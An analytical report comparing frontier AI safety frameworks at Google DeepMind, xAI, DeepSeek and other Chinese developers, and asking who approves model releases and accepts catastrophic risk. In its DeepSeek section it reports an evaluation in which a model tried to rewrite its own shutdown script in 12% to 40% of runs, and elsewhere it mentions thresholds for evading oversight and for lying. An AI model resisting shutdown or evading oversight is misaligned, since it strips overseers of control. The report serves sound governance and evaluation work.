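Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, discloses less about who makes catastrophic-risk decisions than Microsoft or Amazon does. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), Google can release a model that has reached a danger threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. The framework does not specify whether this function is a person, a department or a committee, and it does not mention any executive, office or council.

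For less than eight months in 2025, Google's framework named three councils and gave them authority to approve plans for handling a dangerous model, but not to approve its release. Google wrote in a separate February 2026 report that a Launch Review forum approves model releases. Version 3.1 of the framework, published two months later, does not mention the forum.

### Names added in February 2025 and dropped in September

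*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced version 1.0 of the framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind built it around capability thresholds, which it called Critical Capability Levels. For example, a model reached one of the biological levels if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Staff would test models regularly to get a warning before a model reached a level, and would then write a response plan with security measures and other safeguards.

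Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* does not specify who would approve the plan. "We" would formulate it and, if the safeguards were not ready, put deployment or development on hold or take other precautions. The company was also exploring how to alert "relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model set off an alarm. That phrase appears under a heading about external authorities and experts, so it probably meant governments, not an internal council. The acknowledgements credit seven people with leading the work, including Demis Hassabis, then chief executive, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, but the framework does not make any of them responsible for a decision about a model. Version 1.0 was a pilot that Google DeepMind aimed to implement by early 2025, which partly excuses the omission.

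Version 2.0 of the framework, dated 4 February 2025, added a section on governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). When a model reached an alert threshold, the response plan would need approval from "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework.

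No other version is as specific, but this wording still committed Google to little. "Such as" allowed it to use a body outside the list, and "and/or" allowed one council to approve a plan without the others. The councils also gave their approval at an early stage. Before general release, Google DeepMind needed a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards had made the risks acceptable. Version 2.0 left the ruling on the safety case to "the appropriate corporate governance body", which it did not identify. A council might still have stopped a release at the earlier stage, because a response plan could put deployment or further development on hold.

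Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, dated 22 September 2025, has no governance section and names no councils. Staff still write response plans, but the framework no longer assigns anyone to approve them, and it drops the sentence about putting a model on hold. It also replaces the "body" that ruled on safety cases, a term that normally means a group that meets, with a "function", which could be a whole department or one manager.

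*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, did not mention these deletions. Google may have made them to avoid revising the framework whenever it reorganised its councils. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, still listed version 2.0's councils for Google DeepMind when it compared how AI companies oversee risk.

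| | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councils named | None | Three | None | None |
| Who approves a response plan | Not specified | Bodies "such as" the three councils | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who must be satisfied before release | Not specified | "The appropriate corporate governance body" | "The appropriate governance function" | "The appropriate governance function" |
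| Who checks that Google follows the framework | Not specified | The AGI Safety Council | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |
| Who reviews changes to the framework | Not specified | Not specified | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

### What the governance function decides

Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, gives the function more to do. Google added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds at which a model could cause "significant" but not "severe" harm. There are two so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for models that could get around basic human oversight. The function now has four tasks:

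- It decides whether the residual risk is acceptable before Google gives outsiders access to a model that has reached a threshold of either kind.
- It makes the same decision before employees put some of these models to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.
- It can let a small private release, for instance to a few trusted testers, go ahead without a full assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities.
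- It reviews material changes to a safety case after deployment.

The first two tasks effectively let whoever performs the function block a model's deployment by withholding approval, because deployment takes place "only after" the function has accepted the risk.

That decision requires a lot of judgement. When assessing residual risk, Google can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and whether another company's model is just as dangerous and less protected. Google acknowledges that such assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Unlike Anthropic's policy, Google's framework does not require board approval when a decision relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

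### Decisions made before the function is involved

Google's staff settle several important matters first, and the framework refers to them only as "we". Suppose they have finished a new version of Gemini, Google's main family of models. They begin by judging whether it has improved enough to need a full assessment. If it has, they test it for dangerous abilities, including any that would help someone make a chemical weapon. There are then three possible results:

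| What staff conclude | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The model has reached no threshold | The framework deems the risk acceptable, and the function has nothing to decide |
| It could help a group with modest resources cause significant harm | The function must accept the residual risk before release |
| It could help such a group cause severe harm | The function must accept the residual risk, and staff must also write a safety case |

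The framework does not define the difference between significant and severe harm or specify who decides which is which. As at Amazon, the people who run the tests strongly influence who else gets involved.

The missing approver for response plans also matters, because some Gemini models have already reached alert thresholds. Under version 3.1, a response plan can include resetting the alert threshold if staff judge that the model is far from the Critical Capability Level and its risks are still acceptable. Under version 2.0, such a plan would have needed approval from a council or a similar body. Now the same staff could apparently receive an alert, decide that it came too early and reset the threshold. They may often be right, since Google designs these alerts to trigger early, but a second person should check their decision.

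For any model that reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google also recommends a level of protection against theft of the weights. The model can go ahead without that protection if "we otherwise assess" that the existing security is adequate, or if "we" judge that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Publication is irreversible, so it would be useful to know who makes that judgement. But publishing the weights would count as an external deployment, so the function would still have to accept the residual risk.

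### The governance section of version 3.1

According to the change log, version 3.1 includes a "description of our internal governance structure". The description is three sentences long. Google calls the structure "well-established and comprehensive" and says the duties of judging and reducing risk are "clearly defined and allocated" throughout the company. It also mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, with escalation procedures.

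A company of Google's size could hardly release models without assigning duties internally, but Google has not published those assignments, so outsiders can't check how clear they are. The framework also does not specify who receives cases that staff escalate. The new glossary defines "safety case" and "alert threshold" but not "governance function" or "governance bodies".

Google's three sentences closely follow the governance wording of California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. They may be enough for a public document, since neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to identify publicly who approves a model.

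The vague wording also makes the framework hard to violate. If version 3.1 is the one Google must follow in California, the state's Attorney General could object to a release for which nobody had accepted the residual risk. But if any group had accepted it, Google could argue that this group was the appropriate one. Meta and OpenAI could less easily make that argument because their voluntary frameworks assign the decision to specific positions, although OpenAI's allows a delegate.

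The framework also does not specify who adopts changes to it. Google reviews the framework at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the new version and an assessment of how well the company has followed the old one. These bodies do not have to approve either document.

### Four bodies that Google names elsewhere

Google has described several internal bodies outside the framework, and one of them may well be the governance function. In April 2025, Google DeepMind published its approach to building AGI safely and described the two of its own councils that version 2.0 of the framework had named. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a senior director who led work on responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Legg, the company's chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council.

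| Body | Leaders or members | Role | Advice or decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Ibrahim and King (co-chairs in April 2025) | Evaluates research and projects against Google's AI Principles, and advises teams | Advice; under version 2.0 it could also approve response plans |
| AGI Safety Council | Legg (leader in April 2025) | Studies extreme risks and recommends safety measures | Advice; under version 2.0 it could also approve response plans |
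| Launch Review forum | Not specified | Approves model releases | Decision |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior managers of Google and directors of Alphabet, its parent company | Makes recommendations on the long-term effects of AGI | Advice |

In April 2025 Google DeepMind described the first two councils as advisers, but the framework then in force let them approve response plans. Google deleted their names from the framework that September, which removed the only published evidence that either council could decide anything about a dangerous model. They may still have that power, but nothing in version 3.0 or 3.1 shows it.

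The Launch Review forum has the clearest power over releases. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) says that Google DeepMind's model launches go to this forum, "which approves model releases". This wording, unusually direct by the standards of Google's framework, makes the forum a decision owner, at least for launches. The report does not list the forum's members, identify its chair or explain how it votes. It also does not mention a right of appeal, so it is unclear whether a senior executive could overrule a refusal.

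The forum is the most natural candidate for the "appropriate governance function", since both have to approve a model before release, but they may be different bodies. The function also rules on some uses inside Google, which are not launches in the usual sense. Google could also have one group accept the catastrophic risk before the forum considers everything else about the launch, from child safety to legal problems. And if the forum were the function, Google could easily have named it in version 3.1.

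The Launch Review forum's approval covers only models. New applications built with them go through other reviews, some of them run by forums for particular kinds of product. A Gemini model that the Launch Review forum has approved could therefore be added to Google's web browser after review by a different group. This division of labour is sensible for most risks, but it would work badly if the browser gave the model an ability that nobody had considered when approving the model.

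The AGI Futures Council, whose members include Alphabet directors, only offers "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management. The topics it covers include safety and security, and Google describes its subject as long-term opportunities, risks and impacts. The *Progress Report* mentions no role for it in approving releases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also only makes recommendations, but its advice concerns particular models.

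Tom Lue was Google DeepMind's spokesman when it published version 2.0 of its framework. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) identified him as general counsel and head of governance. The framework did not mention his post. His title suggests he might run a governance function, but neither that nor his speaking to the press about the framework shows that he makes decisions under it.

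### Criticism of the governance section

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review written in a personal capacity by a member of the research organisation GovAI, makes the most direct criticism. The review is favourable overall and welcomes the lower thresholds, the stronger security and Google's apparent decision not to write a separate compliance framework. But it calls the new governance section "thin" and objects that the section leaves out who makes each decision, how staff escalate a case, who can stop a release, and how Google settles disagreements between its teams.

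The text of version 3.1 supports this. The *Progress Report* partly answers the question about blocking a deployment, since a forum that approves releases can presumably refuse one. But Google described the forum's role in a general report on its AI work and can reorganise the forum without amending the framework. Google has not explained what happens if, say, its biosecurity experts think a model is too dangerous and the team that built it disagrees.

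Google could describe how a case moves up the organisation, and whether one objection is enough to stop a launch, without identifying any employees. It could fairly answer a demand for names by saying that they go out of date and that regulators can ask for details in private, but the reviewer did not ask for names.

Google does not appear to have responded publicly. On the day it released version 3.1, it added a short note to Flynn and colleagues' announcement of version 3.0. The note covers the new thresholds and the fuller account of risk management but not the governance section.

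### Changes at Google since April 2026

Version 3.1 still appears to be in force in December 2026. It was the latest on Google DeepMind's list of versions in late July. On 23 September, Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026) described rules that match it. The following month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the company's most powerful model against the same two kinds of threshold as version 3.1. The next annual review is due by April 2027. Google promised yearly updates in version 3.0 but only yearly reviews in version 3.1, so it could complete a review without publishing a new version.

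Google's leadership has changed much more than its framework. In August 2026, Hassabis moved from chief executive of Google DeepMind to a strategic role as chairman, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). The Straits Times linked the change to delays, departures and pressure for quick results.

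At OpenAI, a new chief executive would automatically become the decision owner, but the effect of Kavukcuoglu's appointment is much harder to judge. He might chair the Launch Review forum, appoint its members or have no vote in it. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public on 30 September (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Outsiders could not tell from the framework whether he, the forum or somebody else had made that decision.

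Google also moved the team that supplies much of the evidence for risk decisions. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported in late August that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people would leave Google DeepMind in early September for the global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026, on the Russian technology site iXBT) says the team assesses the risks of Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Some people inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting dangers in new models.

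The move may help because staff who test a model for catastrophic risks no longer report to the executive who wants to finish it, whereas Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk still reports to an executive in that position. But their new organisation has to defend Google's interests to governments, and an alarming test result could be just as unwelcome there. They will also work further from the engineers, who are often the first to notice that a model can do something new.

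It is unclear how the reorganisation affected the two Google DeepMind councils. King, a co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council, worked on responsibility in 2025 and so may have moved with the team. Version 3.1 mentions neither council, so Google could have merged, moved or closed them without changing the framework.

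## xAI: risk owners whom the framework does not identify

xAI makes the Grok models. Its framework assigns responsibility for catastrophic risk only to "risk owners", and it does not disclose their names, titles, rank or number. Google's framework refers to a governance function that must accept the risk before a release, but xAI's mentions no such body. None of the two drafts and three finished versions that xAI has published since February 2025 specifies who accepts a risk or approves a release.

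Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired it in February 2026. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Its latest framework appears to be the one that took effect on 30 June 2026, which uses the name xAI.

### How the risk-owner clause changed

xAI (2025) introduced risk owners in a draft Risk Management Framework dated 10 February 2025, as the deadline it had accepted in Seoul arrived. The owners would be responsible for "proactively mitigating" Grok's risks, which means reducing them before they cause harm. As an example, xAI would assign one owner each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. In a second draft ten days later, xAI (2025) kept the same wording.

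In the draft, xAI stated that it intended to assign each risk a single owner. This would have let an outsider ask who was responsible for the risk of cyberattacks, for example, and expect one name. The draft covered only future models that xAI had not begun to develop, and xAI promised an updated version within three months.

The updated version is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the draft. In it, xAI (2025) dropped the example, leaving no indication of how the owners would divide the work. xAI put the clause in the present tense but wrote only that "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners", without stating that it had appointed any. The owners' only stated task was to mitigate identified risks.

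On 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a revised version under a new title, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and stated that it complied with the law. This version also required the risk owners to carry out periodic audits "to enforce framework implementation" and to watch for critical incidents and imminent threats. Their sources for this monitoring included internal tests, automated alerts and public comments on X, the social network where Grok answers users.

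The audits were the biggest addition in any version, because "enforce" implies some power over colleagues who ignore the rules. They also created a conflict of interest. An owner who had chosen the filters against cyberattacks would later have to check whether xAI had followed its own rules on filters, and would have a reason to find that it had. The EU's Code of Practice separates the role of managing a risk from the role of checking how it was managed.

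xAI (2026) left the audits out of the June 2026 version. It also moved the clause on risk owners out of the governance section and into one on incident reporting. The owners still have to mitigate risks and watch for incidents, and their sources now include warnings from employees and feedback from users.

| | Draft (February 2025) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
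| Section that contains the clause | Responsibility for Risks | Responsibility for Risks | Governance Approach | Incident reporting |
| One owner for each named danger | Yes, as an example | No | No | No |
| Owners mitigate risks | Planned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owners audit compliance | No | No | Yes | No |
| Owners watch for incidents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Numerical limits for deployment | Sample figures only | Two | Two | None |
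| Who accepts a risk or approves a release | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The new governance section mentions legal and compliance reviews, which may have replaced the audits. The reviewers could be more independent than the risk owners were if they work outside the model teams, but xAI does not specify who they are. The June text has no change log explaining why the audits were removed from the framework.

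The deletion could have a legal effect, since California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. xAI could have broken its December framework by skipping the audits, but the June version doesn't require them.

### Why a risk owner is not a decision owner

Suppose tests show a new Grok model could help an amateur break into a power company's network. The risk owner for cyberattacks has the model trained to refuse such requests, adds a filter and orders another round of tests. Determined users still get past the protections once in every thirty attempts. The owner has done the job the framework describes, but somebody still has to decide whether that rate is low enough.

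The person who decides whether to release a model could be the risk owner, the owner's manager or Musk. xAI's framework does not give risk owners the power to hold back a model or the right to be consulted before its release. It also gives them nobody to appeal to if a colleague decides to release it.

Their position in an emergency is similar. Owners watch for threats, but the power to cut off users or shut down a system belongs to an unspecified "we". xAI has also weakened the commitment. In the 2025 drafts, it said it "would" temporarily shut down a system if leaving it on materially and unjustifiably increased the likelihood of a catastrophe, but since August 2025 it has said only that it "may" do so. OpenAI's monitoring rules are more definite, because they specify when particular teams should pause an activity.

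xAI may have given its owners more authority in internal documents. Risk ownership in the EU Code belongs to senior executives, who might well approve releases too. If xAI uses the term in the same way, its risk owners and decision owners could be the same people. But the framework sets no minimum rank, so an engineer with no say over releases could also be a risk owner.

### The "final decision" of June 2026

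xAI's first draft relied heavily on numbers. It stated that safeguards were adequate "only if" Grok's results on the relevant tests were within set limits, though the limits themselves were still placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology. Fixed limits would have left less for a decision-maker to decide, although somebody would still have had to choose them.

The August and December texts set two limits on deployment. Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its rate of dishonesty had to stay below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. But xAI also said it would "balance various factors" when deciding on a deployment, and that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh a bad result on a particular test. For example, a model with dangerous hacking skills might be worth giving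 to trusted users if it helped defenders more than attackers. This exception is sensible, but xAI did not specify who would judge when it applies.

In December, xAI added that it reviewed test results and safeguards before deploying a model, and reviewed risks such as the model evading oversight before using it extensively inside the company. The framework did not identify the reviewers in either case.

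The June text is stricter in some respects. xAI promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", and it has removed the passage about benefits outweighing a bad result. The promise also covers more than Amazon's framework, which restricts only public deployment. But xAI also removed both numerical limits. Each risk must now meet acceptance criteria that include a safety margin, but the framework does not specify those criteria. The outcome therefore depends much more on who decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the quoted wording does not identify that person.

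The same section refers to a "final decision" that reflects an overall judgement of the evidence, including how reliable the tests were, but xAI does not assign that decision to anyone. Microsoft's framework also uses the words "final decision", and it assigns the decision to its Executive Officers or their delegates.

xAI doesn't make clear which decision it means. The phrase probably refers to deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, because the sentences just before it are about that, and a parallel passage in OpenAI's compliance framework is explicitly about the same decision. But it could also refer to approving a release, since the section as a whole is about whether to proceed with a model.

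### Wording shared with OpenAI

OpenAI published that framework about a month before xAI's revision took effect. Two sentences on governance are nearly identical in the two documents. OpenAI lists "managing risks across the lifecycle of our models" among its internal practices, xAI uses the same phrase, and both then mention "ongoing legal and compliance reviews".

The main difference is that xAI's governance section ends after the two shared sentences, while OpenAI goes on to list the companies and the board with legal responsibilities and refers readers to the appendix on who makes final decisions.

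The wording of California's law probably explains some of the overlap, but not why the two companies also share several sentences about residual risk. In one, both say they review "the risk tiers" for each category of risk before accepting it. OpenAI's framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but xAI's framework doesn't set out any.

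Most likely, either xAI adapted OpenAI's text or both companies worked from the same template. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee for safety, while xAI's framework describes nothing comparable. The shared wording fits both companies equally well despite this difference, so outsiders can learn very little from it about how either company makes decisions. xAI may define its tiers in a document it has not published.

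### Whether anyone is publicly in charge

xAI does not appear to have named a risk owner, or anyone else with authority over these risks. The closest thing to a name comes from the press. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, described Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, as having led the company's research and safety efforts. Ba announced his departure on 10 February 2026. Leading safety efforts could include approving models, but the description is a journalist's, and it does not establish that Ba was a risk owner or made the final decision on any release.

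SpaceX has not filled the gap in the parts of its stock market filing that deal with management. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, lists three executive officers for 2025:

- Musk, the chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman
- Gwynne Shotwell, the president and chief operating officer
- Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer

None of their titles refers to AI safety. The board oversees the company's most significant risks in general terms, while management is directly responsible for assessing and managing them. SpaceX planned to set up an audit committee and a committee for pay and nominations. The board can create others, but the section on committees does not mention one for AI.

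The company knew about the new rules. SpaceX's initial filing in May listed the AI laws of the EU, California and New York as regulatory risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). None of those laws requires a developer to tell the public who approves a model.

xAI also had a practical reason not to publish names. Half of its founding team had left by February, as Nolan reported, and in March Musk wrote that the company was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes an investor group's complaint that SpaceX had left Musk's remark out of its filing. SpaceX did warn investors that it was still putting a management team in place for its AI business. Any list of names would soon have been out of date, but xAI could have avoided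 that problem by giving the decision to an office.

The turnover also makes the lack of names a bigger problem. If the risk owner for biological weapons left in the spring, outsiders cannot find out whether anyone took over. Job titles may not help much either. In a July job advertisement, *Quality Program Lead, X Safety* (2026), SpaceXAI describes its organisation as "flat" and says that leadership goes to people who show initiative, so a risk owner's influence may depend more on personal standing than on the role.

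Musk can very probably make the final decision if he wants to. Before the share sale he held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX. Only a majority vote of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he held 93.6% of that class. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's board have at least some formal power over their chief executives' decisions, but it is hard to see who at SpaceX could overrule Musk.

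This does not make Musk the decision owner under xAI's framework. The same reasoning would make him the decision owner for everything SpaceX does, including rocket launches. The framework does not require staff to tell him about a dangerous test result or get his approval for a release. A much more junior employee could accept a serious risk without breaking any published rule. At OpenAI, a junior employee could do so only if Altman had delegated the decision.

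Risk owners who cannot stop a release have to persuade someone who can. Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed in California in June 2026. Kim claims that xAI fired him for raising concerns about the risks of AI to humanity, and that his efforts to put guardrails on Grok made him a target for the company's leaders. These are allegations, and nothing public indicates that Kim was a risk owner.

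The June framework took effect three weeks after Kim sued. It omits xAI's promise, made in every earlier version, that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously and with protection from retaliation. There is no evidence that the lawsuit prompted the change, and employees may still have such protection by law or under internal policies. The June text lists "employee escalation" as one way for xAI to learn of incidents. But an employee who thinks a colleague has wrongly approved a model may have no incident to report yet, and the framework no longer offers a confidential way to object.

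## Chinese developers: what has been published about who decides

Of nine leading Chinese developers, only DeepSeek appears to have published a frontier safety framework of its own. The framework, published on 3 December 2026, is a 12-page summary of the company's internal policy on large-scale risks. The policy gives some release decisions to a committee, so it is more specific than xAI's framework, but DeepSeek does not appear to have named anyone on the committee.

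We found no published framework for the other eight (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai), though any of them may have an internal procedure. At least six of the eight have signed joint safety commitments, but these don't require them to identify who approves a model.

### How DeepSeek sorts its models

DeepSeek runs its models on its own servers, offering access through a website or an API, and publishes the weights of many of them for anyone to download. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model that DeepSeek has cleared for its website needs separate approval before it can be released for download.

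The separation makes sense because the filters on DeepSeek's servers, like those on Amazon's, do not protect downloaded copies. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, evaluated one of DeepSeek's models in November 2026. The model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% of the time without them. Whoever approves the release of weights has to decide whether the 40% rate is tolerable. DeepSeek now promises to test every model without its filters before publishing the weights.

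The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each of these areas, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model that people can already download and with the leading models that companies offer only through their own servers. It then puts the new model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | How the model compares in that area | What DeepSeek needs before publishing the weights |
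|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest downloadable model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but behind the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the model is to a "red line", stronger safeguards, tests without filters, and the committee's approval |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | A similar analysis showing a margin of safety, an internal record of that margin, and the committee's approval |

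Suppose a new model writes ordinary software no better than its rivals but is better at hacking than any downloadable model. It would count as L2 for cyberattacks, whatever its average score on other tests, and DeepSeek could not publish its weights without the committee's approval.

### What the committee decides

The committee is called the AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. The members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary.

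Unlike OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, this committee has the power to decide on one kind of release. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an L2 model needs the committee's "explicit approval".

Press accounts of the policy don't specify how the committee votes, who appoints its chair, or whether Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, sits on it or can overrule it. If each of the seven teams had one seat and the committee decided by majority, colleagues who built the model or hope to sell it could outvote the safety team, whereas a requirement for unanimous approval would give the safety team a veto.

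According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the committee also supervises the policy that it implements. The EU's Code of Practice keeps those two roles apart. At an earlier stage, DeepSeek does make the teams that evaluate models independent of the teams that manage releases. This should help the committee get unbiased test results, provided that the evaluators also choose the tier.

DeepSeek has published only a summary, so the full policy may well settle some of these questions. But even the full policy might not name the members, and DeepSeek could replace all of them without the public noticing. An outsider who objected to a release would know which body approved it and which teams its members came from, but not their names.

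### Releases that may not need the committee

An L1 model does not need the committee's approval, so the choice of tier can determine who takes part in the decision, much as test results do at Amazon and Google. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. An evaluator who thinks a model is slightly worse at hacking than the best downloadable one can therefore keep it from going to the committee for review.

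The tiers also change as other companies publish stronger models. If a rival released the weights of a model that was very good at hacking, DeepSeek's next model might count as L1 for cyberattacks even if it could do a lot of damage. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that attackers already have the rival's model and would gain little from a weaker one. But every developer can use this argument in turn, and the committee would have no formal part in judging it. At Anthropic, by contrast, more people must approve a decision that relies heavily on such comparisons. The tiers can also make DeepSeek stricter with itself, because when its own model is the strongest available for download, any better successor is at least L2.

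It is less clear who approves a powerful model for use on DeepSeek's servers. 程 lists the committee's approval among the general conditions for L2 and describes only the tests without filters as specific to published weights, which suggests that the committee might have to approve online use as well. 刘 and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* mention its approval only in connection with weights. If its approval is needed only for weights, a model as capable as any in the world could go online without the committee's agreement, though DeepSeek could withdraw it later.

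DeepSeek also promises not to make any release whose residual risk it finds unacceptable. The committee presumably makes that judgement for L2 and L3 weights. For all other releases, the published accounts of the policy attribute the judgement only to the company, as xAI's framework does.

DeepSeek says the model card it publishes with each future model will confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, list the risks covered, summarise the results and give the reasons for release. It does not promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models or to say who approved the release, although it could easily add a line saying that the committee had done so. The policy came out five months after the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the company a failing grade, and it is too new for anyone to have seen how the committee handles a difficult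 case.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework

DeepSeek took some of its red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, according to ChinaTechNews. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, wrote the framework. Like METR's template, it is non-binding guidance that developers can adopt.

The laboratory applied the first version to existing models in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assessed seven areas of risk and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. Green means a model is suitable for routine deployment, yellow means it needs stronger safeguards, and red means development or deployment should halt. The project's website, AI45Lab, also recommends re-evaluating models periodically and keeping a separate version of each assessment.

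The framework's zones and red lines set out what should happen after a test, but a company that adopts them still has to choose who rules that a model is in the red zone and whether that person can make the model's developers stop. DeepSeek's reported use of the framework concerns only the dangers that count as red lines. There is no public sign that DeepSeek based its committee's design on the framework, and no other company that has adopted it was found. According to a Tsinghua University page about the 2025 report, international AI safety institutions have adopted the work, but the page doesn't mention any developers.

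Concordia AI now has unusual influence over DeepSeek's decisions for an outside organisation. It helped write the red lines that DeepSeek refers to, and DeepSeek commissioned it to evaluate the model that tried to avoid being shut down. 程 describes that evaluation as independent. But Concordia only supplies evidence. It has no reported seat on the committee, unless the members invite it as an outside expert, and no reported power to stop a release.

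### Zhipu and MiniMax after Seoul

Zhipu made a firmer promise than DeepSeek, and much earlier. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the only Chinese frontier company to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Signing committed it to publishing a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, but none was found almost two years after that deadline. MiniMax and another Chinese company, 01.AI, joined the commitments on 7 February 2025, only days before the summit, according to MLex (2025). No framework was found for either company.

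METR's list of the twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025 supports this. It includes no Chinese company, though it does include Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi, which both signed the Seoul commitments. The list could have missed a document available only in Chinese, but a company that had promised the British and South Korean governments a public framework would have had good reason to draw attention to such a document.

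Zhipu has nevertheless shown that it can hold back a model. In August 2026 it said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards.

A person or group at Zhipu must have decided that the model was too dangerous to publish at once and that a two-week delay would probably be enough, but no public statement was found that identifies them. Even a framework that named no one would have let outsiders check whether the model had reached a threshold, and whether Zhipu was allowed to publish the weights after two weeks if the safeguards were still too weak. Without one, they can't tell whether the delay followed a rule or was a one-off decision.

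### The AI Industry Alliance commitments

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, the AI Industry Alliance published Chinese companies' own set of commitments. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that seventeen companies signed, and finds that Chinese commitments of this kind largely mirror those made elsewhere.

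AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. They promised to set up teams for AI safety and risk management, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

The promise about teams is the closest the Chinese commitments come to specifying who is responsible. It is useful because a company without such a team would struggle to find out what its models can do, but a company could keep the promise without giving the team any say over releases. The Seoul commitments require each company to publish a framework, where it can explain how it decides. AGORA's summary of the Chinese commitments lists no similar requirement.

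CAICT and several partners, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, published an expanded version in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The Chinese security site Secrss reports that this version added promises on international cooperation and on preventing risks from frontier AI. CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to put the promises into practice. Such disclosure could show which team at each company has power over releases, but no published follow-up that does so was found. In January 2026, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* still described an overall, systematic framework for action as an urgent need for the industry.

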